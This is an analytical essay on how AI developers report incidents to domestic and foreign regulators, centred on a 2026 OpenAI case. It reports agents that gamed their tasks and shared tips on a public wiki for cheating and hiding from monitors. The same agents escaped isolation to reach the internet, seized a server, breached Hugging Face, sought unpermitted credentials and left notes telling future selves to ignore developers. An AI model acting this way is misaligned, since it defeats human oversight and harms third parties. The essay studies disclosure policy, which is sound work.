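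Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies any data stored in China without the approval of the Chinese authorities. Violators can be fined up to 5 million yuan and, in serious cases, lose their business licence. An AI regulator that can investigate and fine companies may well count as a law enforcement body, so a Chinese developer that sent it server logs without permission would risk these penalties.

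A home penalty changes the calculation in the running example. If the company would also pay a penalty B at home for handing over the report, reporting costs it R + B, and it reports only when

p > (R + B) / (R + cF).

If B is €100m and the fine is collected in full, the probability of detection needed to make the company report rises from about 12% to about 41%. If B is as large as the fine the foreign authority can expect to collect, the company won't report even if detection is certain, so more inspections won't help. The foreign authority would have to negotiate with the other government, or keep the company's products off its market until it gets the information.

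A company with something to hide may use a ban on disclosure as an excuse. Article 36 allows disclosure with approval, so a foreign authority can ask a Chinese developer whether it applied and, if it was refused, for a copy of the refusal. A developer that never applied is withholding the information by choice. The authority can also ask for facts that the ban is unlikely to cover, such as whether there was an incident.

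### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In December 2026, it was hard to separate AI companies' own choices from state control. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

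Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

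EU officials seem to have known much less. They had to assess the risk and reassure the public without enough reliable information, according to a Politico article summarised in Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026). Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, told Politico that Europeans would probably get the most important information late.

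On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They wrote that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and had consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". So the companies chose to tell the US government first, and it then had a say in what everyone else learned. The companies probably had no duty under the AI Act to tell EU authorities, because a weakness found in testing has not yet harmed anyone.

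The companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't work out how long other governments waited to be told. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that talks with the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, began in the summer. Those first talks may have been about the models' general progress in the relevant mathematics, not these particular weaknesses.

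There was a good case for telling the US government first. It could direct the operators of its own sensitive networks, and American companies run much of the software and infrastructure that has to change. Limiting who knew also lowered the risk that attackers would learn the method. Other governments can protect themselves without the method by adopting existing post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. Both companies and both governments also said there was no immediate threat to the public.

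The case for keeping other governments waiting is weaker. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read later, so they can collect more for every month that a foreign ministry keeps using a vulnerable algorithm. The NSA also reads foreign communications, which gives it a conflict of interest whether or not it has exploited these weaknesses. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that European officials and researchers are uneasy about having to rely on US intelligence agencies to judge the security of European infrastructure.

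*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that the US process for weighing secrecy against safety is tilted. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and wants NIST, the US civilian standards body, to speak for the government instead of the NSA. Anthropic had done something similar with separate findings about lattice cryptography, which it showed to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them. But it said those findings had no practical consequences for today's systems, so publishing them carried less risk.

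A short warning to allied governments, with no algorithm named, would have been a reasonable compromise. It would have given attackers roughly the same information that the NSA made public on 2 December. Merely knowing that a weakness exists can encourage others to look for it, which might justify a delay of weeks while the US government checked the findings, but a delay of several months is harder to justify.

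### When a foreign authority hears more

Foreign authorities are not always told less than home governments. The Commission said it had been briefed on the July 2026 incidents before they became public, and OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office although California could not require a report. A foreign authority that can compel disclosure can get more information from a company than a home authority that can only request it. The AI Office can demand documents about an incident whether or not any American agency has seen them.

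The American arrangement, though, is less voluntary than US statutes suggest. Axios reported that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. According to Constantin, Axios compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Washington is likely to learn before Brussels what an unreleased model can do, even though the two sides' laws alone suggest that the EU is better informed. The EU may still know more about incidents that European law covers.

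## What AI developers have left out, delayed or reframed

In 2026 OpenAI had to decide what to tell outsiders about the Hugging Face breach and its agents' takeover of the German wiki. The company has since published a timeline of the breach, and independent researchers have pieced together much of what happened on the wiki. Readers can therefore compare what OpenAI knew at various points with what it had told others.

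### Warnings and a breach, May to July

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's own technical report, published on 26 August. Outsiders can't easily confirm what happened inside the company on a particular day in May, but many of the dates are embarrassing for OpenAI, which is some reason to believe them.

On 8 May an agent in a training run tried to get onto the internet and failed. Within a week, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to leave each other messages on one of its internal servers. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the internet access.

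Other OpenAI agents spent about two months that spring and early summer posting on DseWiki, a programming wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They shared tips for cheating on the tasks OpenAI had set them and hiding the cheating from human monitors. Counts of the posts range from more than 15,000 to nearly 20,000.

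The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and the agents tried to carry on. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the posts stopped abruptly after the site received visits linked to OpenAI's web addresses. The researchers who studied the wiki took this as a sign that OpenAI employees had found the agents and shut them down. Their evidence is circumstantial, but if they are right, someone at OpenAI knew about the wiki well before the public did.

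On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research systems. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, told the maker of the server's software about the flaw the next day, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet a day later, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

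Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, after a further alert, OpenAI connected the attack to its own models. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

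| What OpenAI learned | When it learned this | Public by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents had reached the internet without permission | About 26 May | 26 August | About 3 months |
| A cybersecurity evaluation was causing suspicious activity | 27 June | 26 August | 60 days |
| Agents had taken control of an internal server | 5 July | 26 August | 52 days |
| Its models were probably behind the Hugging Face breach | 20 July | 21 July | 1 day |
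| Agents were posting on the wiki | OpenAI has not said | 4 September | Unknown |

OpenAI released some details earlier in August, including at a security conference on the 5th, so the first three gaps are upper limits. Even so, the company disclosed the breach much faster than it disclosed the earlier warnings. OpenAI could hardly have expected its role in the breach to stay secret, because Hugging Face had already gone public and was looking for the attacker, but the warnings were in logs that only OpenAI could see.

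The first delay may have a more innocent explanation, which is that OpenAI's monitoring failed. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to each other, and a company cannot report a warning it has not understood. A thorough investigation also takes weeks. But a monitoring failure doesn't explain why OpenAI took until late August to publish the whole sequence after it had linked its models to the breach.

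### What came out in August and September

OpenAI's technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face ran to 37 pages. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, but that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The wiki became public nine days later, on 4 September, when a group called the Nightingale Collective published its findings. Reuters reported that day that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks.

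OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September and acknowledged that it had not disclosed it publicly. This is the clearest omission in the case. The technical report describes how agents used an internal server as a message board in May, but OpenAI left out that other agents were using a public wiki in much the same way. In its defence, the report was about Hugging Face, and OpenAI wrote there that it was separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. Still, readers of the 37-page report would not have known from it to ask about the wiki.

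The omission also affected how readers understood the breach. OpenAI attributed it to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks and messages between agents. That description may be fair to the damage, since OpenAI has disclosed nothing else as severe, but it is harder to defend for the agents' behaviour, because the wiki agents had also worked together to cheat and avoid their monitors.

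OpenAI also changed how it described the main model involved. In July it called the model "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In the August report, it described the model as an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release. Both descriptions may be accurate, since engineers sometimes call any unreleased model "pre-release". But the second suits OpenAI better in Europe, where the AI Act exempts research models that are not on the market.

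OpenAI defended its silence about the wiki by classifying the episode as misalignment, for which it said the industry had no reporting standard. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already had a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. OpenAI had no rule for misbehaviour that fell short of a critical incident, but it could have disclosed the wiki without one.

Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI replied that its lawyers had not pressured anyone or discouraged an investigation, but the employees had accused executives. OpenAI's public statement also didn't say when it learned of the wiki, which would show how long it had waited.

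### What Congress and Brussels heard

On 10 August Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose own model had breached three organisations. In the letter to OpenAI (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), they complained that the company had failed to detect the breach for several days and had not released the logs. They also asked how often its models had got onto the internet without permission.

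Both companies replied. On 2 September, Casar called OpenAI's answer "insufficient" because it still didn't include the logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). His reply quotes a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities" in May and afterwards. Another member of Congress, Pat Ryan, said after the wiki story broke that they had asked OpenAI about similar cases and that it had refused to answer.

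On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. The evidence doesn't quite support the conclusion that Congress got only a footnote while the Commission got a report.

OpenAI had answered some of Congress's 23 questions, The Next Web (2026) reports, so Congress got more than a footnote about earlier activity in training and testing. It is unclear whether OpenAI meant that footnote to cover the hijacked German wiki. The European Commission may have heard about the wiki no earlier than the public did. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when OpenAI's report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

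The date on which OpenAI filed the report is not public. If it filed in July, it told a foreign authority about an embarrassing incident that nobody outside the company had discovered, and its later public silence looks much less serious. If it filed on 5 September, officials could already read about the incident in the news. The Commission could settle this by publishing the filing date, without revealing anything else in the report.

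OpenAI did have more legal reason to answer the European Commission than to answer members of Congress. Their letter did not compel a reply, whereas the Commission can fine a company that supplies incomplete information. But the Commission wasn't satisfied with what it received either, and in October it sent both companies formal requests.

Accounts also differ on how the EU first heard of the Hugging Face breach. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, has said that the EU learned of it from a blog post. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before these became public. Foo reported on the EU's talks with the two companies for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

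OpenAI's dates suggest how both could be right. Hugging Face disclosed the attack in a blog post on 16 July, four days before OpenAI says it recognised its own models. OpenAI could not have briefed anyone about its role before then, so officials may well have learned of the attack from the blog and later learned of OpenAI's role from OpenAI itself. In that case, the private briefing came at most about a day before the public announcement. If OpenAI briefed the Commission any earlier, its published dates are wrong.

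Members of Congress were still asking OpenAI basic questions in September. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) requested a list of every website the company's agents had used to coordinate, and asked how the company had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages over several weeks. The request for a full list is useful because it asks OpenAI to commit to the list being complete, so the later discovery of another wiki would show that it was wrong.

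### Whether OpenAI had to report

It is uncertain whether OpenAI broke a reporting rule in either incident, because lawmakers wrote the rules mainly with visible harm and released products in mind. OpenAI's critics often assume that it did break one.

California's SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require injury, death or a catastrophic risk that has caused harm. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The wiki agents' efforts to hide from monitors come closest to this fourth kind. But the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI could plausibly argue that cheating tips on a disused wiki show no such risk. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project,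 an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events.

The wiki fits the AI Act's list of harms no better, since nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable damage. The reporting duty also applies only to models placed on the market, and OpenAI says that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never released. The argument for exemption is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, because OpenAI does not describe it as internal-only. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the wiki agents ran on a released model.

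| Rule | Hugging Face breach | Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Below the threshold, according to state officials | Only the deception category comes close |
| AI Act: listed harm | Doubtful, since a cyberattack alone is not on the list | None shown |
| AI Act: model on the market | Main model no; GPT-5.6 Sol arguable | Unknown |
| EU Code of Practice | Covers serious cybersecurity breaches | No clear category |

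OpenAI reported both incidents to Brussels anyway, though neither it nor the Commission has said which obligation the wiki report fell under. The company may have reported them in case the law did apply. If so, that is some evidence that a vague duty can still lead companies to report, at least once an incident is public or about to be. But a vague duty also lets a company excuse a late report by saying it was never sure it had to file.

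The more serious gap is that the duty to report is linked to the market. A company often tests its most capable models for months before release, with some safeguards switched off to measure what the models can do. OpenAI says it ran the July evaluations this way. An accident may be most likely during these months, when the duty to report is weakest. A rule covering any model able to reach outside systems would fill much of this gap without requiring a report on every failed experiment.

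Bot Mutiny reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in October that the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered issues such as security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The requests reportedly did not concern the wiki. As described, they seem to focus more on whether the companies ran their tests safely than on whether they reported on time.

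By early December the Commission had received replies from both companies and was assessing them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. They also said it could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the research exemption. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers doubt the Act reaches that far. If the lawyers are right, a company could answer every request and still face no penalty for what happened.

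### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

OpenAI published its promised framework on 16 September, along with reports of six more incidents. Models in these incidents hid mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, uploaded files to public websites and communicated between training environments that OpenAI had meant to isolate. One unreleased model left notes telling its future self to ignore messages from its developers, and OpenAI found 27 summaries containing such instructions.

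Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then review it and assign it to one of three tracks (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

| Track | When OpenAI says it will publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, with no fixed limit reported |

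OpenAI says it will favour transparency even when it is unsure how significant an incident is, which is a sensible rule for cases like the wiki. It may publish a first notice before it has finished investigating, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. An employee whose request for disclosure is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators, so the current criteria evidently leave much to judgement.

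The framework would probably not have forced OpenAI to publish the wiki episode quickly. The slowest track is for complex cases that involve third parties, and the wiki belonged to a third party. An employee who objected to the delay could have appealed to senior leaders, but Reuters' sources accused leaders of keeping the episode quiet. It would be much easier to hold OpenAI to its promise if the slowest track had a fixed limit of perhaps 30 business days and started with a short public notice.

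It is also unclear when the time limit for disclosure starts. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six cases as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest to the previous October, about eleven months before publication. Both can be true if OpenAI discovered some of the incidents long after they happened, which is quite possible because it has been reviewing millions of old training and evaluation records. But if the limit runs from discovery, or from the end of a review, outsiders can infer little about how old an incident may be when they hear of it.

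The six disclosures deserve more credit than OpenAI's confirmation of the wiki. Apparently no journalist or researcher was about to reveal them, and a company that wanted to hide its models' failures could have left them out. But disclosing them in September harmed OpenAI's reputation less than it would have in June, because six smaller incidents made the company look only slightly worse after Hugging Face and the wiki. They also supported its argument that the whole industry needs a standard. The theory of clustered announcements predicts much the same timing.

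OpenAI's Kai Chen called the framework voluntary and said the company hoped it would inform shared standards and regulations. Because OpenAI promises to publish incidents, foreign authorities will at least learn of them when the public does. The promise helps them less when an incident is too sensitive to publish, which is when they most need a private report.

### Audits of what developers publish

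The OpenAI case is well documented because outsiders found out about it, so it may not be typical. Broader audits avoid this problem by applying the same test to every claim or company in a fixed set.

A 2026 audit examined 61 public claims by AI developers and found that outsiders could directly verify about 13 of them (21%). This figure doesn't measure the companies' honesty, because a claim that outsiders can't check may still be true. Many of the other 48 claims are probably accurate, since companies have ordinary reasons to keep their evidence private, such as security and trade secrets.

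A one-in-five chance of a check would not deter a dishonest company, even though the company in the running example reports once the chance of detection passes 12%. A company knows which of its claims outsiders can check, and a dishonest one would put its false statement among the 48 they can't. An audit of published claims also misses anything a company never mentioned. Before September, the wiki would not have lowered OpenAI's score, because OpenAI had made no claim about it.

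*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used public disclosures and a rubric to score 16 companies on whether they had kept the promises they made to the White House from 2023 onwards. The average score was a little over half. Most companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Some of them may have had excellent security that they did not describe publicly, while others may have had very little, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. The study also predates the EU's reporting duties, so it is useful mainly as a record of what companies disclosed when nobody could compel them.

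For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which had a new edition in summer 2026, a panel of experts reads public documents and companies' questionnaire answers and gives each company letter grades. The experts can use their judgement to recognise a weak safety plan that a checklist would accept, but they have no more access to a company's incident logs than other outsiders do. A low grade may mean that a company is careless or that it discloses very little, and a company can sometimes raise its grade by answering more questions without changing how it tests its models.

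## How late companies report under mandatory deadlines

AI developers have faced reporting deadlines for little more than a year, which is too short to judge how well the deadlines work. Companies that lose people's personal data have faced them for much longer. California's breach notification law, the first in the United States, took effect in 2003. Organisations reported 197 breaches in Washington State alone in the latest year, according to the state Attorney General's Office's *AG's annual Data Breach Report recommends stronger protections for Washingtonians' personal information*. Companies often report breaches late, and much of the delay can come before any legal deadline starts to run.

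### Where the time goes

After a breach, a company has to detect it, learn enough to count as aware of it under the law, and then write and send the notice. A deadline usually covers only the time between awareness and notice.

Suppose hackers enter a company's systems on 1 March. A monitoring tool raises an alert on 20 March, the company's lawyers conclude on 20 April that the breach is reportable, and the company notifies the regulator on 23 April, 53 days after the intrusion. The company took 34 days to report if the clock starts with the alert, but only three days, within a 72-hour deadline, if it starts with the lawyers' conclusion.

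| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The company becomes aware of a breach of personal data | 72 hours |
| US health-data rule | The organisation discovers the breach, or would have with reasonable diligence | 60 days |
| Washington State law | The organisation discovers the breach | 30 days |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule for listed companies | The company decides that the incident is material, meaning important to investors | Four business days |

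A company can delay becoming aware of an incident by spending little on monitoring its systems, leaving an alert with a team that doesn't handle legal questions, or waiting for an outside investigator to finish. It may do any of these without meaning to hide anything.

Booking.com, the Dutch travel site, disputed when the GDPR's 72-hour period for reporting a data breach had begun. Criminals had obtained login details from hotel staff in the United Arab Emirates and used them to reach the data of more than 4,000 customers. The Dutch data protection authority found that Booking.com was warned of the breach on 13 January 2019 but did not report it until 7 February, 22 days late. The company said it had become aware of the breach only in early February, after its security team investigated. The authority disagreed and announced a €475,000 fine in March 2021.

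The US health-data rule treats an organisation as having discovered a breach on the day it would have found it with reasonable diligence, so ignoring alerts doesn't postpone the reporting deadline. The authority still has to prove what a diligent organisation would have seen, and the evidence is mostly in the organisation's own logs.

The SEC's deadline, in force since December 2023, is the easiest to stretch, because it runs from a decision the company itself makes. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay", but if it takes two months and files four days later, the SEC has to show that two months was unreasonable. The government can also approve a long delay. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had taken customers' call records. It disclosed the theft 84 days later, after the US Justice Department had twice approved a delay on security grounds.

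### How long the delays are

The longest delay is often before the company discovers the breach. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) cites two industry estimates of the average time to identify a breach, 205 days in 2015 and 196 days in 2018. Both estimates come from firms that study or investigate breaches, so the figures may not represent all companies.

The Washington State Attorney General's Office tracks what it calls a breach's life cycle, from the start of the breach until the organisation has restored its systems. The average rose from 139 days in 2018 to 277 in 2019, mostly because organisations took much longer to discover breaches, according to state figures quoted by Dissent (2020) in *Washington State Attorney General's Office 2019 Data Breach Report*. A few breaches that went unnoticed for years can raise an average a lot. Even so, a stricter notification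 deadline would not have prevented the increase, because the deadline is counted from discovery.

The part of the delay that the law covers is hard to measure. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) compared breaches across US states but had to treat the time before and after discovery as a single lag, because only Maine had three years of breaches with discovery dates. California's notices allow the two to be separated, but *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks* (2022) found that about 11% of them lacked either the date of the breach or the date the company identified it. Some of those companies may never have worked out when the breach began, and others may have preferred not to say.

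The best evidence on late reporting comes from American health care. In *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals*, Neprash, McGlave and colleagues (2022) listed 374 ransomware attacks between 2016 and 2021. In these attacks, hackers lock an organisation out of its systems and demand payment. The researchers used news reports and criminals' forums as well as official notices, so they could also find attacks that victims had not reported.

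Of the 374 attacks, 84 did not appear in the federal breach database. Victims reported 203 of the other 290 (70%) more than 60 days after the attack. The share of all attacks reported after the deadline rose from 40% in 2016 to 58% in 2021, while attacks also became more common.

These figures somewhat overstate how many organisations broke the rule. The study counted days from the attack, but the legal deadline is counted from its discovery. The difference is probably small for ransomware, since the attackers have to make themselves known to get paid. The public database also omits breaches that affected fewer than 500 people, so some of the 84 missing attacks may have been too small to appear.

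Penalties for late reporting are rare, so an organisation that knows this has little reason to hurry. Neprash and colleagues suggest that organisations report late because nobody penalises them for it, which is a slight overstatement. In January 2017 Presence Health, an Illinois hospital network, paid $475,000 to settle a federal case about a late notice. For scale, *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* counts 6,612 large breaches reported under the rule between October 2009 and December 2025.

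Contractors filed 993 of those reports. A contractor that discovers a breach has up to 60 days to tell the hospital it works for, and the hospital's own 60 days usually start only then. The government can therefore wait 120 days for a report without either of them missing a deadline. The same could happen in AI when a business that builds on a developer's model is the first to notice an incident, since the developer's reporting period won't start until it learns of the incident.

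### Incidents that companies keep quiet

A study of late notices can't count incidents that nobody reported. Researchers have tried to use share prices to estimate how much companies hide. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) compares cyberattacks that listed US companies disclosed between 2010 and 2015 with attacks that companies kept quiet until outsiders found them.

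Amir, Levi and Livne conclude from share prices that companies hide their more serious attacks. Prices fell by 3.56% on average in the month after outsiders revealed a hidden attack, compared with 0.72% after a company disclosed one itself. Investors should hardly have reacted if companies had hidden only trivial attacks.

Part of the larger fall may have been punishment for the concealment, so the researchers also compared companies' own damage estimates and an index based on the type and number of records stolen. The hidden attacks were again more severe. A harder problem is that the researchers could study only the hidden attacks that came to light. Big attacks are probably more likely to come to light, so those that stayed secret may have been milder.

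They also used Dye's model, in which managers can safely stay silent as long as outsiders are unsure whether there is anything to disclose. They estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. A foreign authority will rarely be that suspicious about an event inside a developer's own test systems.

Clearer rules seem to help. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade their company's shares before disclosing an attack when state law clearly required them to report it. When the reporting threshold left more to their discretion, they tended to trade on the information they were withholding, so they evidently understood that the attack mattered.

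A company can also report an incident on a day when few people will notice. Foerderer and Schuetz, in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* (2022), studied more than 8,000 breaches and measured how busy the financial news was on each day from 2008 to 2018. An announcement can fall on a busy day by coincidence, so they looked at days that companies could predict would be busy. These were dates when many firms published quarterly results, according to Technical University of Munich's *Companies report data leaks on heavy news days* (2022).

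Companies announced 4.44% more breaches when the predictable news was one standard deviation heavier. The median company lost $347 million in market value after announcing a breach on an average news day, and $85 million when the news was one standard deviation heavier.

An increase of 4.44% is small, so most companies probably didn't choose the date this way, and the method can't identify those that did. Some may have found the breach while preparing their own quarterly accounts, but that doesn't easily explain why the pattern was stronger for severe breaches and for those with internal causes, which are more embarrassing for a company.

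In October 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber learned of the theft in November and concealed it. The company paid the hackers $100,000 through its programme for rewarding security researchers and had them sign confidentiality agreements. At the time it was answering questions from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about an earlier breach, and it did not mention the new one. The public learned of the theft a year later, after Uber had changed its chief executive.

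In September 2018 Uber agreed to pay $148 million to the 50 US states and the District of Columbia. Two months later the British data protection authority fined it £385,000 and the Dutch authority fined it €600,000, together less than 1% of the US payment. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission and concealing a felony, and the judge later sentenced him to three years' probation.

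The Dutch authority fined Uber €600,000 for reporting about a year late and Booking.com nearly as much, €475,000, for reporting 22 days late. It decided the cases under different laws, so the fines are not directly comparable. Still, a company that has already missed a deadline would conclude from them that waiting another eleven months would add very little to its fine.

Companies can also disclose an incident but leave out how serious it was. In October 2024 the SEC settled with four technology companies that hackers had reached through SolarWinds software. Unisys paid $4 million, Avaya $1 million, Check Point $995,000 and Mimecast $990,000, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC found that Unisys had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk although it knew of two intrusions, and that Avaya had mentioned access to a limited number of emails but not to at least 145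 files in its cloud storage. Two of the SEC's five commissioners dissented, arguing that the agency was second-guessing companies over details that investors did not need. Their objection is somewhat persuasive for minor details, but much less so when a company describes a known intrusion as hypothetical.

### The deadlines for AI incidents

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm. Its list does not include the 72-hour limit that many guides give for reports to the AI Office; that limit comes from the GDPR.

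| Rule | Incident | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company becomes aware that its model was involved |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Same |
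| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The company discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The company determines that an incident occurred |

Under the bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025, the reporting period began when a company either determined that an incident had occurred or knew enough to reasonably believe that one had. When the governor signed it that December, the official summary mentioned only a determination by the company. The difference matters because a company can delay a determination by continuing to investigate, even when it already has reasonable grounds to believe that an incident occurred.

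The EU Code's reporting period starts even later, because a developer that knows about an attack has no deadline until it learns that its own model was involved. OpenAI says it connected the Hugging Face attack to its own models on 20 July 2026, so the five-day limit would have expired on 25 July, twelve days after the break-in ended. If OpenAI had taken another month to make that connection, the deadline would also have been a month later.

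The Code looks stricter if its deadline runs from the earlier warnings. OpenAI found on 5 July that the agents had taken over an internal server. If that takeover was itself a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had to report it by 10 July, the day before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. It is debatable whether the takeover was serious enough and whether the Code applied to an unreleased model. But a five-day deadline could have produced a warning before anyone outside OpenAI was harmed.

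The Code also requires a company to report when it only suspects, "with reasonable likelihood", that its model caused the harm, but it counts the days from when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement. A company could claim that it suspected this involvement but was not yet aware of it. The Code is best read as counting from reasonable suspicion, since otherwise the duty to report suspicions would have no deadline. The Commission could confirm this in guidance. Its draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't settle the question because, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out, it covers high-risk AI systems, not the general-purpose models that the AI Office supervises.

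After the first report, the company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The first report doesn't have to include a root-cause analysis or any pattern of near misses. The company must add these to its updates as they become available, but the full account is due only in the final report. The company largely decides when an incident counts as resolved, so it also has some control over when the final report is due.

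Near misses can also reach the AI Office through a company's Model Report. If a near miss seriously undermines the company's argument that its model's risks are acceptable, the company must update the report within "a reasonable amount of time". It must then send the update within five business days of its own management approving it, or within 15 if the AI Office agrees and the company sends an interim report at once. A slow approval process can therefore delay the update by weeks without breaching the five-day limit.

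Ordinary data-breach laws may cover some AI incidents sooner. In November 2026 Washington's attorney general proposed requiring organisations that use AI to tell residents when an AI agent gains access to their personal information without authorisation, according to Law360's *Wash. AG Proposes Notice Rule On AI Personal Data Access*. The requirement would apply even if nobody had died and the model was not on the market.

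### What would shorten the delay

The obvious reform is a shorter deadline. The Washington State Attorney General's Office's *2024 Data Breach Report* recommended cutting the state's limit from 30 days to three. It cited a 2006 survey of people whose data had been misused. Of those who took six months or more to discover the misuse, 30% lost at least $1,000, compared with 10% of those who discovered it sooner. The survey doesn't show that faster notices caused the difference, since losses can grow the longer a theft goes on. But people can't protect themselves from a breach they don't know about, and a month is a long time to leave them exposed.

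Foerderer and Schuetz also favour tight deadlines, because a company with three days to report can't wait weeks for a busy news day. But the Code's deadlines for AI incidents are already short, and cutting them further would mostly give companies a stronger reason to put off becoming aware of an incident. It would be better to count the deadline from an earlier point, when anyone at the company has good reason to suspect an incident, and to require less information in the first notice.

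The Code requires a company's first report to describe the chain of events and the company's response, although the company can say which details it doesn't yet know. The EU's NIS2 Directive, which covers cybersecurity at essential services, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month after that. The AI Office could similarly ask for a few lines within a day, naming the model and the suspected harm, and keep the Code's existing deadlines for the rest.

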